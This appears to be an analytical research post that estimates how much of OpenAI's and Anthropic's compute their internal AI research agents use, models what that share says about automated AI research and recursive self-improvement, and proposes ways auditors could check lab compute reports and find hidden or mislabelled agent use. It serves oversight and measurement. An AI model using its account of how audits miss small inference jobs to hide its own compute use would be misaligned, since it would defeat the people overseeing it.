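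The change between August and October is more reliable than the estimates for either month. Headcount and the gap between price and cost affect both months about equally, so they mostly cancel out. The minimum grew by a factor of about 3.5 and the lognormal estimate by a factor of about three. OpenAI's total compute would have had to triple in two months for the share used by its researchers' agents to stay constant, which is hard to believe.

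A possible switch to more expensive models could exaggerate that trend, and so could the restrictions on Astra, which may have made mid-August an unusually low starting point.

### An estimate from Anthropic's count of agents

Anthropic has published no comparable spending figures for its researchers, but it reported in September that roughly 30,000 agents were active on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An outsider needs to know how many tokens an agent uses per second, and how many a chip can process, to estimate the number of chips those agents require.

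One clue to the pace of Anthropic's own agents comes from Sacra, which reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets for the company. If all of them ran the whole time, each used about 2.9 tokens per second. A model writing continuously would be much faster, so the agents probably spent much of the time waiting for searches and programs to finish. Sacra doesn't specify whether the count includes cached tokens. Other agents may work much faster. DeepSeek's models wrote about 20 tokens per second for each request, and a lab could run models several times faster than that for its own staff.

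The chip estimate starts from DeepSeek's published figures for one day, which give 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800. Anthropic's rate is probably lower, given longer contexts, faster service and perhaps larger models, so the table also includes two lower rates, chosen for illustration. The table shows how many chips 30,000 agents would need at each rate if they all generated tokens continuously.

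| Pace of each agent | 1,850 tokens per second per chip | 500 tokens per second per chip | 100 tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 tokens per second | 47 chips | 174 chips | 870 chips |
| 20 tokens per second | 324 chips | 1,200 chips | 6,000 chips |
| 80 tokens per second | 1,297 chips | 4,800 chips | 24,000 chips |

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its fleet, but its spending gives a rough idea. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $9.863 billion would rent about 1.1 million chips for the whole third quarter. The 30,000 agents would then have used between 0.004% and 2.1% of the fleet. At $2 per chip-hour, the fleet would be twice as large and the percentages half as high.

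These figures count only the tokens agents write, not the tokens they read. In the forty-call example, the agent read about two and a half new tokens for every token it wrote. At DeepSeek's rates, including that reading would slightly more than double the chip time, raising the largest figure in the table to about 51,000 chips, or 4.6% of the fleet.

The estimate would be higher still if the agents read much more. If every agent read 100,000 new tokens a minute, day and night, reading alone would take about 12,400 chips at DeepSeek's speed. If Anthropic's chips were slower than DeepSeek's by the same factor as in the last column, the agents would need about 230,000 chips, or 21% of the fleet. It is very unlikely that 30,000 agents all read that fast all the time, but the published count doesn't rule it out.

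### Checking the agent count against other figures

The throughput estimate depends on technical guesses, but the hourly cost of agents elsewhere offers a useful comparison. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock for the third quarter, they worked about 66 million hours.

In OpenAI's August figures, its researchers' agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or 24.8 hours, for each human workday. Dividing the minimum of $940 by 24.8 gives about $38 per agent-hour at list price. If Anthropic's agents had cost that much per hour, the total would have been $2.5 billion in the quarter, or about 25% of its compute spending. If the list price were 6.5 times the cost, the share would be 3.9%, close to the upper end of the throughput estimate that includes reading.

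The lognormal estimate of $3,770 a day works out to $152 per agent-hour. At that rate, Anthropic's agents would have cost about $10.1 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill, so at least one of the assumptions behind that figure must be wrong. OpenAI's prices may be well above its costs, Anthropic's agents may use much less compute per hour than OpenAI's, or Anthropic may have had fewer than 30,000 agents running around the clock.

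The biological search suggests much lighter use. At the list prices Sacra gives for Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, 210 million tokens would cost between $2,100 if they were all uncached input and $10,500 if they were all output, or 11 to 53 cents per agent-hour. At those rates, 30,000 agents would have accounted for less than 0.4% of Anthropic's compute spending. Since $38 is about 70 times 53 cents, a count of agents is not a reliable guide to compute use without knowing what the agents were doing.

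How long the 30,000 agents ran is also uncertain. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the newsletter thezvi, which makes 5.7 active agents per employee. If the agents ran 24 hours a day and employees worked eight, there would be about 17 agent hours for every human hour. But the company study that Inc. Russia cited found a ratio of about six to one in August.

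The two figures would agree if 30,000 agents were active during working hours and few ran at night. The average over a whole day would then be nearer 10,000, which would lower every estimate based on the agent count by about two-thirds. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the study may have covered only some employees.

### What the estimates rule out

OpenAI's researchers very probably did not use most of the company's compute to run their agents in October. With 1,000 researchers and $50 billion of compute a year, half of the total would be $100,000 per researcher per workday. Based on the percentiles, the lower 90% of researchers could have contributed at most $10,400 to that average, so the 100 heaviest users would have had to use almost $900,000 a day each. If OpenAI's costs are below its list prices, their usage at list prices would have had to be even higher.

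A share of 10% or 20% is harder to rule out. If the research organisation had 3,000 people, use followed the lognormal curve and list prices did no more than cover costs, the October share would be about 17%. That combination seems unlikely, because API prices normally have to cover more than chips, but each assumption is possible on its own. The published figures for October fit any share from a fraction of 1% to the high teens, and low single digits are a reasonable guess.

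Anthropic's 30,000 agents may use only a small part of the company's compute. Most of the throughput estimates put the share below 1%. It would reach 25% only if the agents used as much as OpenAI's do, ran constantly, and cost their full list price to run.

The estimates for the two companies overlap, but they aren't independent because both rely on figures from DeepSeek's service. The OpenAI estimate uses the service's ratio of price to cost, and the Anthropic estimate uses the speed of its chips. If frontier models are much more expensive to run than DeepSeek's, both estimates are too low. They also aren't precise enough to show which company's agents use a larger share of its compute.

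A few more figures would narrow the ranges considerably. With the average use per researcher, outsiders would not have to guess how much the heaviest users consume. OpenAI must already have that average, since it can calculate percentiles. The ratio of internal cost to list price would remove up to a factor of six and a half of uncertainty. For Anthropic, the most useful figure would be the number of chip-hours the 30,000 agents used in a week.

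### Why these estimates leave out agent-launched compute

Both direct estimates count only what agents read and write. OpenAI's daily totals omit the training runs its agents submit, and each of the 30,000 agents at Anthropic counts the same whether it launched a large training run or fixed a spelling mistake.

One published figure covers both kinds of compute, but only for a small project. The nine agents that Anthropic gave a safety problem in April used about $22 of compute per agent-hour, including their experiments. If all 30,000 agents had used compute at that rate throughout the third quarter, they would have used about $1.5 billion of it, or 15% of the total. But most agents probably don't work on open research problems, and those that do may launch much larger experiments than the nine did. Nine agents on one project are too small a sample for estimating Anthropic's broad share.

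Company accounts can put an upper limit on the broad share, because agents and the jobs they launch both fall under training, research and internal use. The ceiling of roughly 66% to 73% for Anthropic therefore applies to the broad share too. Agents' own inference could hardly account for all of that compute, but the broad share could come closer because agents could in principle submit most of a lab's experiments and training runs.

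However, the accounts don't establish a minimum for the broad share, because Anthropic would book a training run under R&D whether a person or an agent submitted it. If agents had submitted half of the $5.93 billion of work in the first half of 2026, the broad share would have been about 33%, but the figures in the accounts would have been the same as if agents had submitted none.

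## What the share reveals about automation

Even an exact figure for the direct share wouldn't settle how much AI research agents have taken over from people. The case for treating a rising share as a sign of automation, which is also the reasoning behind Metric 12, has three premises:

- Agents do research work that people would otherwise have done.
- That work uses inference, which a lab can measure.
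- The more of the work agents do, the more of the lab's compute they need.

If these premises are true, more automation raises the share. But a higher share shows that automation has increased only if nothing else could have raised the share.

Agents' work uses inference, but people might not otherwise have done that work. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company is unlikely to have hired eight times as many engineers to write it, so much of this code is probably work that people would not have done without agents.

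In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Kwa (2026) points out that writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic models, he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if Kwa is right, research may have grown much less than the amount of code, and much less than the compute that agents used to write it.

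### What else can change the share

More efficient inference can lower the share, as Chan and colleagues warn, but it can also raise it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic says its Opus 5 reaches similar performance with an average of 26% fewer compute steps. If the agents at the invented lab in the ledger used 26% less compute, they could do the same month's work with about 3 units instead of 4. But more efficient agents are worth using for more tasks. If staff then gave them twice as much work, the agents would use almost 6 units, and the share would rise.

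Waste raises the share without adding any research. Agents use compute even when they keep repeating a failed search or write code nobody wants. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed automated tests. Some rejected code is still useful as a draft. But if a lab's agents use more compute and its staff reject more of their work, the extra compute is weak evidence of automation.

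One way to detect waste is to measure how agents' results change as they spend more. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this, the expenditure horizon, based on problems that people have already worked hard to optimise. It includes the cost of both labour and the compute for experiments, and shows how agents' scores change with spending. If further spending hardly improved the results of a lab's agents, doubling their compute would nearly double the direct share and add almost no research.

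Customer demand affects the share by changing how much revenue a lab gives up to run agents. Suppose a task takes an agent 40 GPU-hours, and an employee could do it in $100 worth of time. If customers would pay $2 per GPU-hour, using the agent costs the lab $80 in lost revenue, which is less than the cost of the employee. If customers would pay $4, the agent costs $160, so the lab saves money by giving the task to the employee. Less of the research is then automated, even though the agents are just as capable.

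Training runs can change the share from month to month. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. Suppose the invented lab's final training grew from 12 units to 30 and took the extra 18 from experiments. The agents' direct share would stay at 4%, but their share of the combined compute for agents and experiments would rise from 7.7% to 11.8%.

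The agents' work can grow without their share of compute rising if the lab's total compute also grows. If the invented lab doubled its chips but not its staff, and divided the chips as before, the direct share would stay at 4%, but the agents would do twice as much work per employee.

### How a lab would divide compute between agents and experiments

A standard model from economics shows what would happen to the share if agents did all the research labour. Suppose a lab divides a fixed amount of research compute between its agents, which use *A*, and its experiments, which use *E*. Final training and customers' requests are outside the calculation. Three numbers determine how much research the lab gets from each way of dividing the compute:

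- *q* is the agents' efficiency, or how much research labour they do per unit of compute.
- *w* is the weight of labour relative to experiments, between 0 and 1.
- *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments.

Research effort = [*w* × (*q* × *A*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + (1 − *w*) × *E*^((*s* − 1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

The lab gets the most research when moving a little compute from agents to experiments, or back, would no longer help. That happens when:

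*A* / *E* = (*w* / (1 − *w*))^*s* × *q*^(*s* − 1)

If *s* is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains that researchers might need fewer experiments if they designed them more carefully or chose better ones. If *s* is below 1, the two are complements, and better ideas are of limited use until someone tests them in experiments that take a lot of compute.

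The table shows a lab with 100 units of research compute and a weight of 0.5. Its agents at first do one unit of labour per unit of compute, then become 16 times as efficient.

| | At first | After, if *s* = 0.5 | After, if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for agents | 50 | 20 | 94 |
| Compute for experiments | 50 | 80 | 6 |
| Labour done by agents | 50 | 320 | about 1,500 |
| Research effort compared with the start | 1 | 2.6 | 8.5 |

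With *s* = 0.5, the agents' share falls from 50% to 20%. If the lab kept half its compute for agents, it would have far more ideas and code than it could test, so it moves 30 units to experiments. The agents still do 6.4 times as much labour as before, because each unit of compute now produces much more labour.

With *s* = 2, the share rises to 94%. The agents' labour can replace most experiments and now takes much less compute, so the lab shifts compute from experiments to agents. If *s* were exactly 1, the share would stay at 50% however efficient the agents became.

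The elasticity also determines whether there is a limit to how much research a lab can get from better agents alone. There is no limit with *s* = 2, but with *s* = 0.5, even infinitely efficient agents could only raise this lab's research effort to four times its starting level, because it would still have just 100 units of compute for experiments.

These results assume that only the agents become more efficient. If the same advance also made experiments 16 times as efficient, the lab would have no reason to move compute between agents and experiments, and the share would stay at 50% for any value of *s*.

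### Why the share can rise and then fall

Labs still employ human researchers, so the compute they give to agents also depends on how much work agents take over from people. Suppose the same lab has staff who do 50 units of research labour, and that agents could do any of that work. The lab divides its compute in the way that produces the most research.

| Agents' efficiency (*q*) | Agents' share of compute, if *s* = 0.5 | Agents' share of labour, if *s* = 0.5 | Agents' share of compute, if *s* = 2 |
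|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 15% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 78% |
| 16 | 18% | 85% | 94% |
| 64 | 10% | 93% | 98% |

At an efficiency of 0.25, agents do so little work per unit of compute that the lab is better off using all its compute for experiments. As agents improve, the lab starts giving them work, and their share of compute rises for either value of *s*. If *s* = 0.5, the share starts to fall once agents do most of the labour. By then, little human work is left for them to take over, so the lab uses further gains in efficiency mainly to free compute for experiments.

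A single measurement of the share therefore can't show how automated this lab is. If *s* = 0.5, agents use 25% of the compute whether they do a third of the labour or two thirds. The ledger's figure of 7.7% is even more ambiguous, because in this model it would fit both a lab where agents do about 5% of the labour and one where they do about 95%.

In the model, more chips can also raise the agents' share of compute even when the agents haven't improved. With an efficiency of 1 and *s* = 0.5, doubling the lab's compute while keeping the same staff raises that share from 25% to 37.5%, and raises the agents' share of the labour from 33% to 60%. More of the research is automated because the lab got more chips and didn't hire more people.

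### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whether the share eventually falls depends on whether the true elasticity is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they looked at how much more compute per employee the labs used in response. If compute became 1% cheaper relative to labour and labs used 2% more of it per employee, the elasticity would be 2.

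Two ways of fitting the data give opposite answers. The baseline version uses the amount of research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The alternative uses the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

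The estimates differ because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. A fixed amount of compute cost less each year relative to wages, but an experiment close to the size of the largest model cost more. Labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over the same period. This looks like a switch to the cheaper input in the baseline version, which uses the cost of a fixed amount of compute, and like continued reliance on an increasingly expensive input in the alternative, which uses the cost of a near-largest experiment.

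The next table applies these estimates to a lab where agents do all the labour. As before, the weight is 0.5, and the agents start with a 50% share of compute and become 16 times as efficient. The table also includes two of Whitfill and Wu's checks on the baseline.

| Version of the estimate | Elasticity | Agents' share of compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 99% |
| Baseline, data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 79% |
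| Baseline, compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 43% |
| Near-frontier experiments | treated as 0 | 6% |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. But the difference between 1.49 and 0.89 matters for the agents' share, which rises in one case and falls in the other.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for the labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs made up less than half of OpenAI's research compute spending that year, unless "training" in the news report covered much more than final runs. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

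The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the near-frontier estimate. It implies that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation they fitted. Once the equation adjusts for training compute, only headcount can still vary with prices. A result near zero therefore shows that headcount varied little with relative prices, and provides hardly any evidence about whether labour can replace experiments.

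The baseline estimate avoids that problem, but its main result comes from a period when Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the labour, and agents might substitute for experiments more or less easily than people do. A lab could learn more from its own records of compute use. If agents already do most of the research labour and a cheaper model makes them more efficient, a fall in their compute relative to that of experiments would suggest an elasticity below 1. This test is less useful while agents are still taking over work from people, because their share can then rise whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

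Whitfill and Wu wanted the elasticity for a different purpose, to find out whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. They consider this plausible if the elasticity is above 1 but not if it is below 1. A high elasticity would therefore make agents' compute a better gauge of automation and rapid self-improvement more likely.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's research comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcounts, code output and about 15 interviews with key staff. It also saw "AI agent inference spend over time", which is the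 numerator of the direct share, measured in dollars.

METR bases its main conclusions on other evidence. The most precise one comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

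METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making development about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.1 with METR's lower and upper figures for the acceleration.

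Most outside estimates suggest that Anthropic's agents use little of its compute, perhaps less than 1%. If so, they may be having this effect with very few of its chips, so a small share isn't evidence that agents matter little. It also doesn't show that they have replaced researchers, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

Staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing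 and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

The benchmark trend has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on research that is hard to check. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. AI also didn't cause every advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, an earlier model, were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that model's jump.

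METR acknowledges that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The agents' share of compute could therefore have risen along with the pace of progress without causing much of the early acceleration.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower until recently. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the pace had doubled. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of that report with other internal data and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. KSL adds that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free tokens and access to their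 models.

The study also provides some evidence, though limited, that the elasticity is above 1. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If labour and experiments were strong complements, rapidly improving agents should sooner or later run short of experiments to learn from. But Anthropic may be adding chips fast enough to avoid that shortage, and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

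Outsiders can't check that reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks.

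### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic's September index measures automation by who does the research. According to the index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so both figures depend on how accurate those ratings are.

The index and the direct share can't have grown in proportion unless the share started extremely low. AI-led work increased at least 26-fold in six months, and if agents' share of compute had grown by the same factor, a 4% share in February would have been more than 100% by August. If the share didn't start that low, a unit of agents' compute now supports much more AI-led work than in February. Agents that could barely manage a project alone in February may have needed only a little more compute to finish it in August.

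A figure of 26% also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose the index measures work by how long people would have taken to do it. If AI-led work took no human time and people did everything else at their old speed, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as much work. METR's estimates imply a larger, 1.7-fold effect, but they also include AI's help with work that people still lead.

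Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and found, in a result quoted by thezvi, that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Six months of rapid growth is little data for such a forecast. But if the trend continued and experiments became the main constraint, the agents' share of compute could start falling just as they took over most of the research.

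### Combinations that would be informative

The share would be much more informative about automation if combined with the compute that agents launch, the hours people spend on research and the amount of research the lab produces. The table gives the most likely explanation for several combinations of these measures over the same period.

| Direct share | Agent-launched compute | Human hours | Research output | Most likely explanation |
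|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | Same or up | Agents are replacing human work |
| Up | Same | Same | Up | Agents are helping people do more |
| Up | Same | Same | Same | Agents waste compute or use a costlier model |
| Same | Up | Same | Same | Agents submit jobs that people used to submit |
| Down | Up | Down | Up | Agents are more efficient, and the lab needs more experiments |
| Down | Down | Up | Down | The lab has moved chips to customers, and people have taken work back |

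A falling direct share combined with rising output is the easiest pattern to misread, because the falling share looks like less automation. Suppose that a year later the invented lab still uses 100 units in total, but its agents use 3 units instead of 4 and launch 40 units of experiments instead of 18. Its staff spend 30% fewer hours on research, and the lab produces twice as many useful results. The direct share has fallen from 4% to 3%, while the broad share has risen from 22% to 43%. The drop in staff hours and the doubling of useful results suggest that much of the rise in the broad share is real automation and not just a change in who submits the jobs.

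Research output is the hardest of these to measure. Lines of code are a poor measure because agents can write more code without producing more research. A better measure would be how much less compute the lab needs to train a model of a given quality, since this tracks improvements in method rather than larger training runs. METR had access to historical data of this kind at Anthropic. The lab would still need to allow for delays, because an idea that an agent tests in March may not improve a released model until the autumn.

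Human hours are easier to count but can also mislead. If researchers spend the time they save on new projects, their total hours won't fall even though agents have taken over much of their old work. Hours per completed project would show the change better. Session logs could help estimate this, and METR has investigated this approach using 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code. Its *Notes* describe the method as a way to find an upper limit on productivity gains.

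Even a complete set of figures would show only that the changes happened together. A lab could learn more about cause if its agents suddenly lost compute for reasons unrelated to how its research was going, such as a security restriction. If output per researcher fell in the teams that lost their agents but not in similar teams that kept them, the agents were probably doing useful work. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August would be hard to use as a test, because they affected both the models its researchers were experimenting on and the models they could use for help.

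## Reporting the share and checking it

Outsiders could estimate the agents' share much more accurately if labs published a few more figures, but they would still depend on the labs' own counting. Labs make honest mistakes. METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. Labs may also have reasons to misstate a figure. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation for fear that governments would intervene. A company that sells coding agents could also gain from overstating it.

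### What a report should contain

To turn the invented lab's ledger into a report, suppose each of its 100 units is a million GPU-hours, so the total is about what 139,000 chips provide in a 30-day month. A real lab would be unable to classify some of its compute. In this version, 2 million of the 48 million GPU-hours of experiments have no purpose label, so they get their own line.

| Item | Entry |
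|---|---|
| Period | 1 to 30 June |
| Total capacity | 100 million GPU-hours, on chips the lab controls |
| Final training runs | 12 million |
| Experiments | 46 million |
| Synthetic data | 0 |
| Evaluation and safety monitoring | 5 million |
| External serving | 28 million |
| Internal agents | 4 million |
| Idle or failed capacity | 3 million |
| Unclassified | 2 million |
| Agent-launched compute (part of experiments) | 18 million, with another 5 million of unknown origin |
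| Direct share | 4% (range 3.7% to 8%) |
| Broad share | 22% (range 21.7% to 31%) |
| Changes to earlier reports | None |

The ranges come from gaps in the lab's records. Its serving chips ran for 32 million GPU-hours, but its token logs account for 29.7 million, of which customers used 26 million and agents 3.7 million. For its best estimate, the lab scaled both figures up proportionally to total 32 million, which gives the agents 4 million. If none of the missing 2.3 million went to agents, the direct share is 3.7%. If agents used all of the missing hours and all the unclassified hours, the share is 8%. The top of the range for the broad share also includes the 5 million GPU-hours of experiments that the lab couldn't trace to a person or an agent.

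A lab might be tempted to put its 2 million unclassified hours under experiments, where they would hardly be noticeable. Doing so would lower the top of the range for the direct share from 8% to 6%, even though the lab had learned nothing new about its agents.

The lab should also fix the reporting period in advance, for example by reporting every calendar month. Allocations can change a lot within a week, as they did at OpenAI after the restrictions on Astra, so a lab that chose the week afterwards could pick a flattering one.

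When a lab changes a definition, it should recalculate its earlier figures. Suppose the invented lab starts in July to count the models that monitor its agents as part of running those agents, which raises its direct share from 4% to 5%. If the lab restates June as 5%, readers can see the trend is flat. If it no longer has the records to do that, it can publish July under both definitions. The lab should keep the original figure available beside the new one. METR similarly published its original review of the risk report and an updated version with an appendix on the differences.

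### Four ways to check the figures

The easiest check is to compare the sum of the categories with the lab's capacity. Suppose an auditor counts the chips listed as in service each day, multiplies by 24 hours, and gets a total of 100 million GPU-hours for June. If the categories add up to only 94 million, the lab has probably left out a cluster. If they add up to 104 million, it has counted something twice, perhaps by entering rollouts under both training and inference.

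Checking that the categories add up to capacity only works if the lab measures idle time directly. If it calculates idle time as whatever is left over, the categories will always add up. Even with a direct measurement, the check can't detect a relabelled workload. The lab could relabel 3 million GPU-hours of internal agent use as experiments, and the total would still be 100 million while the direct share fell from 4% to 1%.

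**Token logs against serving hours.** The auditor converts the logged tokens into GPU-hours and compares the result with the hours the scheduler recorded for the serving chips. In the June report, the logged tokens account for 2.3 million fewer GPU-hours than the scheduler recorded. The auditor should examine this gap before the lab scales its figures up, because scaling spreads the missing use across all users and hides it. A gap that is largest at night probably comes from idle chips, while one that stays the same around the clock more likely comes from a server that handled requests without logging them.

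The comparison works only for chips in the serving fleet, so it would miss agents running on research clusters. It would also miss employees' agents that used customer accounts, because their compute would be counted but labeled as customer use.

**Scheduler totals against invoices and power.** Cloud invoices are useful evidence because another company wrote them. If the invoices show 60 million rented GPU-hours in June and the scheduler shows 55 million on the same chips, the lab has to explain the other 5 million. It may have paid for capacity it never used, or a team may have run jobs on those chips outside the scheduler.

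Invoices don't cover chips the lab owns, but electricity meters do. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 139,000 chips draw about 167 megawatts. A meter reading of 200 megawatts would suggest about 28,000 more chips than the lab reported. However, a chip's power use depends on its workload. A 10% error in the assumed power per chip is equivalent to almost 14,000 chips, and the invented lab's agents used only about 5,600. Power readings could therefore expose an unreported data centre, but they are far too rough to confirm the agents' share, and neither they nor invoices show what the chips were doing.

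Relabelling is easiest to find by examining individual jobs. The auditor picks GPU-hours at random from the scheduler's records and finds the job each belongs to, so larger jobs are more likely to be chosen. For each job, the auditor uses the session number to find the agent's log, reads the researcher's instructions, and decides which category and initiator the job should have.

The auditor needs a larger sample to detect a smaller amount of mislabelling. If the lab has mislabelled 5% of its compute, a sample of 60 GPU-hours has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled hour (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it has mislabelled only 1%, the same sample has a 45% chance, and the auditor would need about 300 GPU-hours to reach 95%. The larger sample is worth the extra work when the direct share is 4%, because an error of one percentage point would be a quarter of that share.

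The auditor should also start from a sample of agent sessions and look for the jobs they submitted. An agent's job that the scheduler recorded under a researcher's name might look ordinary in the first sample, especially if it has no session number. This second sample still depends on the lab having kept all the session logs, because the auditor can't trace jobs from a session whose log was deleted or never created.

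None of these checks would find agent use that the lab bought from another company. Moving half of the invented lab's agent work to an outside supplier would cut its direct share from 4% to about 2% without reducing automation. Employees could also use the lab's own model through an ordinary cloud account, and that use would count as partner-hosted inference. An auditor could look for both in expense claims, supplier contracts and network traffic records. The report should give the outside spending in dollars, since the lab can't know how many chip-hours it paid for.

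### How much assurance an audit could give

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors verify labs' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover a lab's computing hardware, including how the lab divides it between development and deployment. They define "compute accounting" as systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described and to reduce the chance of significant undisclosed training or inference. They argue that a lab that can't account for its compute may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditors.

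The proposal has four assurance levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The table gives the parts that concern compute.

| Level | Evidence about compute | Hidden use an auditor could find | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements | None that the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Allocation records and samples of training and testing logs | Careless errors in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
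| AAL-3 | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin, and continuous monitoring | Major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Even fairly small training runs and inference jobs | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-2 audit would probably be enough to check an honest lab's report, since it includes the allocation records and interviews with staff. But auditors at that level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Agents' compute would be easier to hide than a large training run, because agents' work consists of many small inference requests. Only AAL-4 is meant to find that kind of hidden use.

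Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They call compute accounting technically challenging and expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute on trust. For at least the next year, readers can treat an audited share as protection against mistakes and carelessness, but much less against fraud.

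### The dispute over publishing it

A lab has to be willing to publish its share before anyone can audit it. According to Chan and colleagues, disclosing the distribution of compute would expose a lab's resources to its rivals and show how productive its R&D is. They note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. They give only a moderate rating to the capital share of R&D spending, which doesn't separate agents from training.

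A rival could use a published percentage to work out how much a lab spends on agents. If Anthropic had published a direct share of 4% of its compute spending for the third quarter, a rival could have multiplied it by the total of $9.863 billion and learned that Anthropic spent about $395 million on running agents. With a series of such figures, the rival could see how quickly that spending was growing. Anthropic also worries that such information could speed up other developers, an argument it made when it redacted METR's study.

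Anthropic's public position is not entirely consistent. In September it listed compute allocation among the measures the public should have. In October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it cited compute and training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic would publish a broad split between research and customers but keep the finer categories private. The public would then still not see the agents' share.

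In its September report, OpenAI went further in principle, writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It also said it wanted to encourage public disclosure and shared standards of measurement. But it didn't specify which measures a law should require, and it said it would balance transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information. A law based on this proposal could leave out the agents' share of compute, as OpenAI's own report did.

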